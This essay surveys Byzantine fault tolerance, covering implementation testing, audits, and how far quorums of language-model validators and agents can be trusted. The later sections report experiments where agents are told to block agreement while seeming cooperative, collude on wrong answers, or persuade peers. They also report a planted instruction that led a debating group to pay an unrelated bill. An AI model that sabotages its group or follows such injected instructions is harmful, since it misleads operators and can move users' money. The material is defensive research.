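Jepsen, a tool by Kyle Kingsbury, splits the network at random while clients use a system, then checks whether the results are consistent. Winter and colleagues note that such testing has found many bugs in large distributed systems but does not cover malicious behaviour, since every machine still follows its program. Random splits are a good way to test a timing claim, and the tester should also measure how long the system takes to resume after each one.

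Testers should also crash replicas partway through an operation. Wong and colleagues describe a replica that broadcasts a proposal before saving it. If it crashes between the two steps, it restarts with no record of the proposal and may send a different one. An ordinary crash can therefore make an otherwise correct replica equivocate. To catch such bugs, DiemBFT's developers injected random errors into different parts of the code.

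### Proving the core

A model checker explores every state that a simplified and usually small model of a protocol can reach. A machine-checked proof can cover any number of replicas. Engineers have applied such methods to HotStuff, Tendermint, DiemBFT and others. Wong and colleagues are lukewarm about the results, partly because most of these efforts prove only safety, which is often easy to prove on paper. Zyzzyva is a reason to value these methods more highly, because its error went unreported for ten years even though it can occur with only four replicas and two view changes, a case small enough for a model checker.

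A formal model usually treats cryptography as perfect and leaves out storage and networking, so it can't reveal bugs in those parts. Developers also keep changing the code, so the model soon describes a different protocol. In 2017 the KRACK attack on WPA2, a Wi-Fi security standard, exploited a wrong assumption in a formal proof. A partial remedy is to record what the running program does and check that the model allows each step. This has found bugs in real systems. Writing the model can also expose mistakes before anyone runs a checker.

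### What auditors find between paper and code

Many of the flaws that Wong and colleagues report are in details that papers leave out.

In one system, a replica recorded the view number of an incoming message before checking its signature. An attacker could send a message in validator A's name with an invalid signature and a view number far in the future. The replica rejected the message but kept the number, so it discarded A's genuine messages as old. Doing this to enough validators would have stopped the network.

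Another application hashed a block's fields without marking where each one ended. For example, a payment of 100 with a fee of 15 and a payment of 1001 with a fee of 5 both become "10015". Replicas could then agree on a hash while holding different block contents.

A third system's Go code looped over a data structure in a way that left some valid messages out of blocks and broke safety. Wong and colleagues also found a misuse of combined signatures. If validators don't have to prove that they hold the secret keys for their public keys, two of them can forge a certificate that appears to have a quorum's support.

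A protocol's proof covers none of these mistakes, and twins running the same code might not trigger them. Auditors can find some of them by reading the code but may miss others, especially when the code spreads the protocol's steps over many concurrent tasks.

### Bugs found by language models

*Agora* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) automated part of this work with three language-model agents. One coordinates the search, one proposes attack scenarios, and one writes and runs tests for them. The agents found 15 previously unknown logic bugs in four codebases. Five were in Byzantine protocols, four of them in a HotStuff implementation and one in the Sui blockchain's Bullshark code. With the most successful model, each bug cost about $40 to find. Of 46 reports, 12 were false alarms.

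The same models found no logic bugs when they worked alone with tools for reading code, though they found 22 simpler programming errors. The agents also needed to know which faults each protocol was meant to survive. When Liu and colleagues removed the component that supplied this information, all 107 of the agents' reports about the crash-tolerant systems were false. The models dated from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a search that finds no bugs still doesn't prove that the code is correct.

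### A checklist for reviewers

1. Find the quorum formula in the code. For every allowed number of replicas or distribution of votes, check that any two quorums share more than f members, or more than the faulty share of the votes.
2. Delay messages beyond every timeout. Unless the design openly assumes a synchronous network, no two correct replicas should ever decide differently.
3. Run twins through at least two view changes in a row, since the Zyzzyva error doesn't appear after only one.
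4. Make the primary slightly faster than its timeout requires, and have a client send requests that only some replicas can verify. Measure the throughput that other clients get.
5. Crash replicas between sending a message and saving it.
6. Check that the code for handling faults is complete, including view changes and rejected requests.
7. List every difference between the code and the protocol in the proof, and ask who has checked that the proof still applies.
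8. Plant a few bugs, such as a quorum that is one vote too small. If the tests miss them, a clean result means little.

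## Deciding whether to model an AI component as Byzantine

Engineers now use language models to approve changes to cloud systems, judge other models' work and operate software tools. Anyone who puts such a model into a fault-tolerant system has to decide which faults to plan for. The most cautious proposal is to treat the model as potentially Byzantine and let other models outvote it. Voting helps only if the system has a specification that separates correct from faulty behaviour and a believable limit f on the number of faulty components. In a replicated service, the correct replicas must also give matching outputs. These requirements are easy to overlook with ordinary components.

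### The case for assuming the worst

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), deVadoss and Artzt argue that safeguards inside a single model are too weak. Users can word prompts to get around a model's refusals, formal verification does not scale to large models, and a model may only appear to follow its safety rules. To tolerate f faulty models, they propose running 3f + 1 models on the same input, isolating them from one another, and acting only on an output that a protocol such as PBFT has approved. Tolerating one faulty model therefore takes four models and about four times the computation. The models should differ in design, training data, hardware and vendor so they are less likely to make the same mistake. The paper reports no experiments.

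Security gives another, broader reason to assume the worst about a component whose behaviour nobody can predict. Wensley and colleagues reasoned this way about broken circuits, and the reasoning is stronger for language models because outsiders can influence them through the text they read. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a malicious document found in a routine web search can corrupt the long-term memory of an agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) and change its behaviour weeks later. A test run before the behaviour changes might find nothing wrong.

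These are strong reasons to limit what a model can do without supervision. They don't show that other models' votes are adequate supervision.

### Agreement does not make an answer right

One of deVadoss and Artzt's own examples shows the difficulty. Five modules in a self-driving car examine an object on the road. Four classify it as a plastic bag and vote to drive on, and one classifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt present this as a success because the object in their example is a bag.

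Suppose the object is a person under a pale blanket, and the four modules were trained on data in which pale, shapeless objects were nearly always bags. The votes are the same, the protocol works as designed, and the car hits the person. The theorem still holds, because a design for f = 1 is guaranteed to work only when at most one module is faulty, and here four are wrong. But no one can tell from the votes which situation the car is in.

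The majority rule also doesn't account for how much worse one mistake is than the other. If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as braking for a bag, the car should brake whenever the lone module has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. DeVadoss and Artzt recognize that a majority rule can miss a danger that only one specialized module detects, but they describe consensus as conservative because the system acts only when a quorum agrees. That is true when doing nothing is safe, but a moving car that waits for a quorum before braking may hit someone.

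Byzantine agreement can still help if the car's controllers use it to agree on the list of reports, as the generals did with their votes, rather than on the action. Every controller can then apply the same rule, such as "slow down after one report of a person and stop after two", to the same list. With f = 1, at least one of any two reports comes from a correct module. Consensus does not determine the rule, so engineers have to choose it by weighing the possible mistakes.

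He and Yu prove a general version of this point in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. A rule that considers only who voted and how they voted cannot guarantee good decisions, because a good proposal and a bad one could receive the same signed votes. Telling them apart requires something else, such as a deterministic check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a justified limit on how many voters will be wrong together.

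### How many models will be wrong together

Copies of one model belong in a single fail-prone set, because an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten agents running the same model on forecasting questions. Their errors were so similar that the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

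Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choice. On another set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Errors in the answer key could account for some of this agreement, because models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong, but they are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

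For voting, what matters is how much extra information each model adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

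k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation. If r stays the same, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, so a rule requiring unanimity would have approved 29 wrong answers. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so models may do better on clearer questions. In a different test, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones.

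Buying models from different vendors is therefore a weaker defence than deVadoss and Artzt hope. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because even good forecasters will all be wrong when an unlikely event happens, and the models were from an older generation.

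Diversity still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with programs written by twelve models. Voting among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson found much the same with human programmers.

Pairwise correlations are not enough to choose f. Suppose two groups of three models each attempt four tasks:

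| Task | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, C |
| 3 | B | B, C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both groups, each model is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But if all models that get a task wrong give the same answer, a majority vote accepts one wrong answer in group 1 and three in group 2, while a unanimity rule accepts one in group 1 and none in group 2.

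*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that errors shared by many models matter in practice. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted. That is 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, though with only 17 such problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No method that picks one of the models' answers could have been right on those 17 problems.

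Choosing a defensible f therefore requires counting how many models support the same wrong answer on realistic test tasks and planning for the high end of that count. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurement typically every 30 days and whenever a model, its instructions or its tools change. They also warn that shared evidence can matter more than differences between models. An attacker who plants misleading text in a document that every model reads may sway all of them at once, and that document is unlikely to resemble the test tasks.

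### Correct answers that do not match

Correct replicas of a service must give the same answer. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that classical protocols agree on values that are identical byte for byte, which language models do not reliably produce. In *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, He and Yu (2026) give the example of two agents responding to a full disk. One proposes deleting a temporary directory and the other clearing a cache. Both actions may be safe, but a program comparing the proposals would find a disagreement.

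An operator could run copies of one model under fixed settings so that their outputs match, but the copies would then make the same mistakes. Replication needs matching outputs, but replicas must also make different errors if mistakes are to be outvoted. Separately written programs can meet both requirements to some extent because a precise specification defines the right output, but open-ended questions have no such specification.

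Schneider has a client submit each sensor reading as a request, which suggests a better arrangement for a language model. The model can also be a client. It proposes an action, and ordinary deterministic replicas agree on the proposal and execute it identically. PBFT keeps its replicas consistent however many clients are faulty. But the replicas will also execute bad proposals, so the system still needs a way to judge proposals before executing them.

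If models do the judging, they should vote yes or no on one fixed proposal. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents exchanging their own proposals can fail to reach agreement even when n is larger than 3f.

### The honest quorum problem

Suppose an operator asks several models, called validators, to review a change that would give a software account write access to a production system. Every validator proves its identity, reads the same evidence, replies on time and signs only one vote. A quorum approves the change, even though the change breaks a rule meant to keep the account isolated. Each wrong judgment is an epistemic fault, and He and Yu call the situation the honest quorum problem, where "honest" means only that the validators followed the voting protocol.

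He and Yu keep f as the limit on Byzantine validators and add two limits on the others. At most e of the others will approve the same bad change, and at most u will fail to support a good change, because they reject it, abstain or take too long. If approval requires q votes, the system has to meet three conditions, which the table applies to ten validators with f = 1, e = 4 and u = 2.

| Goal | Condition | Votes required |
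|---|---|---|
| Safety: no bad change passes | q > f + e | At least 6 |
| Agreement: two conflicting changes never both pass | q > (n + f)/2 | At least 6 |
| Liveness: a good change can pass | q ≤ n − f − u | At most 7 |

A threshold of six or seven works. If six of the nine non-Byzantine validators run the same model, however, e rises to 6. Safety then requires at least eight votes, but a good change is guaranteed only seven, so no threshold works.

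Agreement does not depend on e or u, because a validator that is merely wrong still signs only one vote. That assumption is reasonable if ordinary software controls the signing key, but much less so if the model can use the key itself.

The safety and liveness guarantees are only as reliable as the estimates of e and u. If each limit holds with 95% probability, both hold with at least 90% probability. Those probabilities apply only to the kinds of tasks used in the measurement. He and Yu note that a few hundred examples are too few to show that bad approvals happen less than once in a million times.

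He and Yu build infrastructure of this kind under the name OpenKedge, so they have an interest in the problem being important. The numbers in *The Honest Quorum Problem* are hypothetical, but *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports tests of a working prototype on 500 invented cloud-management scenarios. A single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while a varied panel approved 0.3% and typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. These results are promising, but the tests left out ambiguous scenarios, where shared misjudgments seem most likely. Some specialist validators could also veto a change, so the improvement did not come from voting alone. In the car example, by contrast, the majority overruled the one module that raised an alarm.

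### Counting wrong judgments within f

A simpler answer to He and Yu is that a validator that approves a bad change is faulty. Under Schneider's definition, a component is faulty when its behaviour does not match its specification. If the specification is "approve only safe changes", every epistemic fault is a Byzantine fault, even if the validator followed the protocol. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) takes this approach and counts agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers as Byzantine, because the other agents cannot distinguish them from malicious ones.

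The validator counts as correct only if its specification is something like "run this model and sign the result", so the disagreement is largely about what the component's job includes.

If f includes validators that make wrong judgments, designers can use existing protocols and proofs unchanged. This also protects the system if a mistaken validator later equivocates, but it requires more validators. In the example, one Byzantine validator and four mistaken ones make f = 5, so the system needs 16 validators instead of ten. With only ten, f can be at most 3, so the system can tolerate only two mistaken validators in addition to the Byzantine one.

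Sixteen is enough only if the six extra validators do not raise the number that can be wrong together. If they run the same models as the first ten, they probably will. If a single input can mislead every validator, then f equals n, and n cannot exceed 3f. He and Yu's thresholds don't solve this either. Their analysis shows that when copies of one model can approve a change by themselves, the risk of a bad approval is at least the chance that the model makes the same error in every copy, which adding copies cannot lower.

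Counting every mistake toward f is safer when validators are cheap, but separate limits make more sense when each validator is expensive and ordinary software controls the signatures.

### Does classical theory still apply?

The theory of Byzantine fault tolerance does not assume that failures are independent, although He and Yu write in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that it does. They also write that this assumption is unsafe for language-model validators.

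The Byzantine fault model lets an adversary coordinate all f faulty components, so it already covers AI models that fail together, as long as no more than f do. In their later paper, He and Yu say the same. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also point out that shared failures matter when they exceed the declared limit or break an assumption used to justify a guarantee.

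The theory also covers random behaviour, since correct components in Ben-Or's protocol flip coins. State machine replication needs matching outputs, but a system can meet that requirement by keeping the model outside the replicas. The impossibility results still apply because a language model is a program.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) shows how designers can stay within the classical framework. It assumes that message delays are bounded, that each group of agents has an honest majority, and that honest agents' poor answers follow a known probability distribution. The last assumption replaces a specification, and it is the hardest to defend when a model receives unfamiliar inputs.

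The classical guarantees hold only under their assumptions, and they ensure that components agree, not that the decision is good. A designer who cannot justify f, the assumed maximum number of faulty components, has no guarantee, but that was also true in the earlier examples of identical programs and shared configurations.

### Participants that act in their own interest

A designer can take a middle position between trusting a component and assuming it may do anything. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into three kinds: Byzantine participants, which may do anything; altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even when it is against their interest; and rational ones, which deviate only if they gain by it.

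Aiyer and colleagues use the example of a backup service in which users store one another's files. Each user would prefer to use other people's disk space without giving up their own. If every selfish user counted as Byzantine, the number of Byzantine users would soon exceed f. They instead design the protocol so that following it is in a rational user's best interest. For example, a participant can withhold further messages from a peer until the peer sends the message it owes. The service tolerates a limited number of Byzantine users and any number of rational ones.

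This approach suits AI agents that belong to different companies. A company paid to validate changes could save money by running a cheaper model than it promised or by copying another validator's vote. The system can discourage this by collecting sealed votes and penalizing validators when later checks find that they approved something harmful.

Incentive analysis works less well for AI models than for companies. Designers can reasonably assume that a company wants money, but they don't know what a model will pursue in an unfamiliar situation. Incentives also can't correct a mistake that a validator hasn't detected. Finally, designers use the analysis to check whether one participant would gain by deviating alone, but copies of a model may all deviate at once.

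### Choosing a model for the component

Whether to model an AI component as Byzantine depends mostly on whether something other than a model can check its output, and on which components can carry out the action. If ordinary software can check an answer, one correct answer is enough, even when most of the models are wrong. If one model has the password to a production system, the other models can't stop it by voting, because it can act before the votes are counted.

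An operator can stop the model from changing the system directly by taking away its password. In He and Yu's prototype, the model only proposes changes, and separate software carries them out after checking the validators' signatures. That software must be the only way to access the system.

| Situation | How to treat the AI component | What to do | What voting adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can check the output | As an untrusted client | Run the check on ordinary replicas and reject anything that fails | Little, though more models may find a valid answer more often |
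| Several models with measured joint errors judge something software cannot check | As fallible validators | Count wrong judgments within f, or set separate limits and keep measuring them | Fewer errors on tasks like those tested |
| Copies of one model judge it | As one fail-prone set | Add a different kind of check | Protection from crashes and occasional random errors, but not from shared mistakes |
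| One model can act by itself | As Byzantine | Restrict its access and put irreversible actions behind a separate gate | Nothing, because no vote can stop the action |

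## Making language-model agents agree when some are faulty

A group of language models that makes a joint decision has to settle on one answer. In experiments where some agents were faulty, letting the agents talk until they agreed was a poor substitute for a protocol, though most of these experiments used small or old models.

### Agents that talk until they agree

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, used a game that should be easy, since no agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends every other agent a number and a short justification, reads what they sent, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all correct agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

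When no agent is faulty, an ordinary program can solve this in one round: every agent sends its number and everyone takes the smallest. In 600 runs without faulty agents, the language models succeeded 41.6% of the time. Of the two open models tested, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. In most failures, the agents were still exchanging numbers when the rounds ran out. Warning that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every agent was cooperating.

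Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight correct ones running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of faulty agents. The faulty agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Games succeeded much less often, again because they timed out. The correct agents seldom settled on a bad number, so the attack mainly damaged liveness. The stopping rule made the attack easier because, with four faulty agents out of twelve, all eight correct ones must vote to stop in the same round. However, the faulty agents had to send everyone the same message, so the game left out equivocation, the behaviour that makes Byzantine faults so difficult.

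### Discarding the extreme proposals

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 correct agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added faulty ones. Under the 3f + 1 rule, 15 correct agents can withstand up to seven faulty ones, but these agents often failed with far fewer. In sets of ten trials with two faulty agents, the success rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the settings. With six, it was 0% whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable protocol exists but not that a group of agents will follow one.

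Anand and Pappas then added a filter that dates from 1986. Before an agent reads the proposals, ordinary code sorts them and discards the f highest and the f lowest. Suppose two of seven agents are faulty. The correct ones propose 18, 21, 22, 24 and 27, and the faulty ones propose 1 and 49:

- **Sorted proposals:** 1, 18, 21, 22, 24, 27, 49
- **After discarding two from each end:** 21, 22, 24

The code cannot identify the faulty agents, and it discards two good proposals along with the bad ones. But two faulty agents can't get a number through the filter unless it lies between numbers that correct agents proposed.

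With the filter, the agents agreed in all or nearly all of 30 trials. The filter also worked when the designers set f higher than the actual number of faulty agents. With f set to six, the agents agreed in all ten trials whether zero, two or four of them were faulty. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively. In a second network, where some agents had no direct link to each other, the agents agreed fairly reliably without the filter, and adding it helped little.

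The filter kept working with more than seven faulty agents, where no protocol can guarantee agreement. Anand and Pappas explain that this limit assumes the strongest possible adversary, and theirs was weak. The faulty agents had instructions to push towards 0 or 50, which is where the filter removes values, and they did not know about the filter. They also sent the same number to everyone.

A single equivocating agent can defeat the filter when there are only three agents. Suppose A proposes 10, B proposes 20, and faulty C sends 10 to A and 20 to B. A holds 10, 10 and 20, and is left with 10 after discarding the highest and lowest. B holds 10, 20 and 20, and is left with 20. A and B therefore keep their original values, however many rounds they run. The aircraft clocks that each took the middle of three readings drifted apart for the same reason.

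### Weighting votes by confidence

Written answers can't be sorted from lowest to highest like numbers, so Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, rank them by confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

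Zheng and colleagues report that seven agents can agree on the right answer even when six are faulty. In the best version of their method, software estimates each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity. When all the agents could communicate with each other, all seven ended with the right answer to every question, although only one started with it.

This does not refute the 3f + 1 bound, because the "faulty" agents were just weaker models. GPT-3.5-turbo served as the faulty agents alongside GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3 8B alongside Llama 3.1 8B. They had ordinary instructions, tried to answer correctly and did not misreport their confidence. In one school mathematics test with the GPT models, 49 of the agents' 70 first answers were right. At most ten of those came from the strong agent, so the six "faulty" agents were right at least 39 times out of 60.

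Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Even so, using the agents' self-reported confidence improved safety judgements only slightly in the fully connected group, where accuracy rose from 25.7% to 30.0%. With a weak model at the centre of a star-shaped network, accuracy fell from 17.1% to 4.3%. The experiments show that a group can sometimes find its best-informed member when no agent lies, but the bound applies to protocols that must also work when some agents lie.

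Lee, Yun and colleagues tested such a lie in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, using groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary replayed a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed the maximum confidence, 1.0, so the other agents tended to adopt its answer.

They compared this with scoring by the receiver. Each agent works on the problem itself, then scores its own answer and every answer it receives, ignoring the sender's claimed confidence. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. The table shows average accuracy before and after six rounds when every agent could communicate with every other.

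| Task | Strong and weak models | Questions | Confidence claimed by sender | Score given by receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 30 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| Harder school mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 500 | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |

The averages include the adversary, so even a perfect result for the other six agents would be about 86%.

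Scoring by the receiver is clearly safer, but seven agents need 91 model calls per question over six rounds, compared with seven calls if each answers once. For the GPT-5 group, the extra calls left average accuracy unchanged. The method also depends on the agents' judgement. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give right answers low scores and discard them. They also tested only one kind of adversary.

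A faulty agent that argues well is harder to contain. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an agent to persuade three Qwen3.5-9B agents of wrong answers, and it cut the group's accuracy from 69% to 25%. The attack still worked against existing Byzantine defences, but training the correct agents on examples of it largely removed the effect.

Running the agents on different models may help. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three-agent debates on difficult mathematics problems, with one agent arguing for a wrong answer. When the other two both ran Llama 3.1 70B, at least one of them ended up wrong on 31% of the problems that both had initially solved. Replacing one of them with gpt-oss-120b, a model from a different company, reduced this to 6%. When both started as GPT-4.1 instead, the same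 replacement reduced it from 9.1% to 5.4%. Some of the benefit may come from gpt-oss-120b being better at mathematics.

### Choosing an answer without a leader

Some systems for language-model agents copy leader-based protocols such as HotStuff. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park object that a faulty leader wastes a whole round, which causes a long delay when models answer slowly. The group may also approve a leader's mediocre answer when another agent has a better one.

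In this design, "worker" agents answer the question independently, and "evaluator" agents then score every answer on five criteria, with up to 20 points for each. The evaluators exchange their scores through a conventional broadcast protocol, which gives all correct evaluators the same scores even if a faulty one tries to send different scores to different evaluators. Each evaluator then combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A minority of extreme scores can't move this point very far. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

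Jo and Park tested this on 100 difficult exam questions, with open models of up to 27 billion parameters as workers and stronger models, such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, as evaluators. The group got 71 right, compared with 64 for a leader who needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one who needs a majority. However, Jo and Park did not run the rival protocols. They assumed that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list. This assumption favors the new design and accounts for much of the difference.

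Another test of resilience used a single question and eight correct evaluators. The faulty evaluators gave full marks to a faulty worker and zero to everyone else. The right answer won with up to six faulty evaluators but lost with seven, even though the correct evaluators still outnumbered the faulty ones by one.

The weak point was the evaluators' judgement. In the same example, non-faulty evaluators gave one right answer scores ranging from 19 to 100, and a wrong answer ranked above two right ones. The broadcast protocol ensures that every evaluator receives the same scores, but it can't make them accurate.

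### Tests on newer models

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) ran 1,872 trials with GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 agents, none of which were faulty. The agents had to work out how many workers a business needed in each of three roles. In the simpler task, each of four agents knew one relevant fact. In the harder one, six agents held facts that overlapped, such as two descriptions of the same contract in different units, or a new contract and its cancellation. Gao counted a run as a success if the agents' final numbers were within one worker of each other and their median was within one worker of the right answer. The table shows how many runs out of 40 succeeded when the agents could explain their numbers.

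| Model | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 5 |

When the agents could share only numbers, they succeeded in 8 of 240 runs on the simpler task and 1 of 240 on the harder one. Explanations and the choice of model both matter. Gao never told the agents to agree, and requested low reasoning effort, so the failures don't show that these models can't agree. The harder task also shows the value of a fixed rule, such as taking the median. With explanations, the agents were both right and in agreement in only 92 of 240 runs, but the median of their numbers was right in 164.

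Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on problems from a mathematics competition, with four correct agents and three adversaries. The correct agents all solved every problem before the discussion, so a majority vote on the original answers would have scored 100%. After the discussion, most of the correct agents still had the right answer to 93.3% of the problems when receivers did the scoring, but to only 10.0% when agents reported their own confidence.

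In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents answered a question and debated it for one round. An orchestrator, another model, then read their answers and decided. Three of the five agents colluded on the same wrong answer. Of the questions the group got right without an attack, the collusion made the final answer wrong on 28.30% with GPT-4o, 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in these tests. There were only 100 questions, so the last figure represents two wrong answers out of 61.

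Two correct agents can prevail over three faulty ones here because the orchestrator weighs the evidence instead of counting votes. The group therefore depends entirely on the orchestrator. When Liu and colleagues gave the orchestrator malicious instructions, every answer that had been right became wrong.

They also had three GPT-4o agents equivocate in their first messages. This changed only 5.66% of the right answers, fewer than collusion did, because the conflicting claims divided support among several wrong answers. But equivocation is most dangerous when it makes correct components reach different decisions, which cannot happen when one orchestrator decides for everyone.

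Debate can also spread a bad idea. In one GPT-4o test, the task was to update an address, but an attacker had planted an instruction that led the agents to read an unrelated bill. An agent working alone read the bill and still only updated the address. In a group of five, two agents initially wanted to pay the bill. After the debate, all five wanted to pay it, and the orchestrator sent the money.

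None of these experiments tested whether frontier models from late 2026 can reach agreement without a trusted orchestrator while faulty members equivocate, or how such models perform against an adversary that knows their defences. The tests on the newest models used groups of at most seven. Newer models may well agree much more reliably than Qwen3 did, but a high success rate against a few scripted adversaries would not guarantee agreement against every adversary.

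### Leaving the protocol to ordinary code

Agents make mistakes in running a protocol that a simple program would not. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), 100 agents computed a checksum and submitted 12 different answers, with 86 agents giving the same one. In another run, an agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents, whereas a program can count messages to check that it has the n − f it needs.

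A better design has ordinary code run the agreement protocol and uses models only for proposals and judgements. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating each agent as a closed box that reacts to messages and specifying the coordination separately. With seven agents, of which up to two may be faulty, a decision could work like this:

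1. **Propose.** Each agent answers before it reads anyone else's answer. Code distributes the answers through a broadcast protocol, so that all correct machines hold the same list.
2. **Discuss.** The agents read one another's explanations and may revise their answers. Code keeps the originals, so that people can later check whether the discussion helped.
3. **Judge.** Each agent scores the answers or votes on one fixed proposal. Code ignores any confidence that an agent claims for its own answer.
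4. **Decide.** Code applies a rule that the designer chose in advance, such as the median for a number or five matching votes for an action. An agent that keeps arguing can't hold up the others, because the code needs only five of the seven to respond.

Agents should not hold the signing keys. If one agent signs a message telling another that a customer is entitled to a $120 refund, the signature proves only that the first agent made the claim. *PCM* (2026) proposes routing tool calls through a separate signing service that the agents cannot control.

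An attacker who misleads a model can then make it approve something bad, but cannot make it equivocate. If the attacker takes over the whole machine, they also control the code, so the agents still need to run on enough separate machines.
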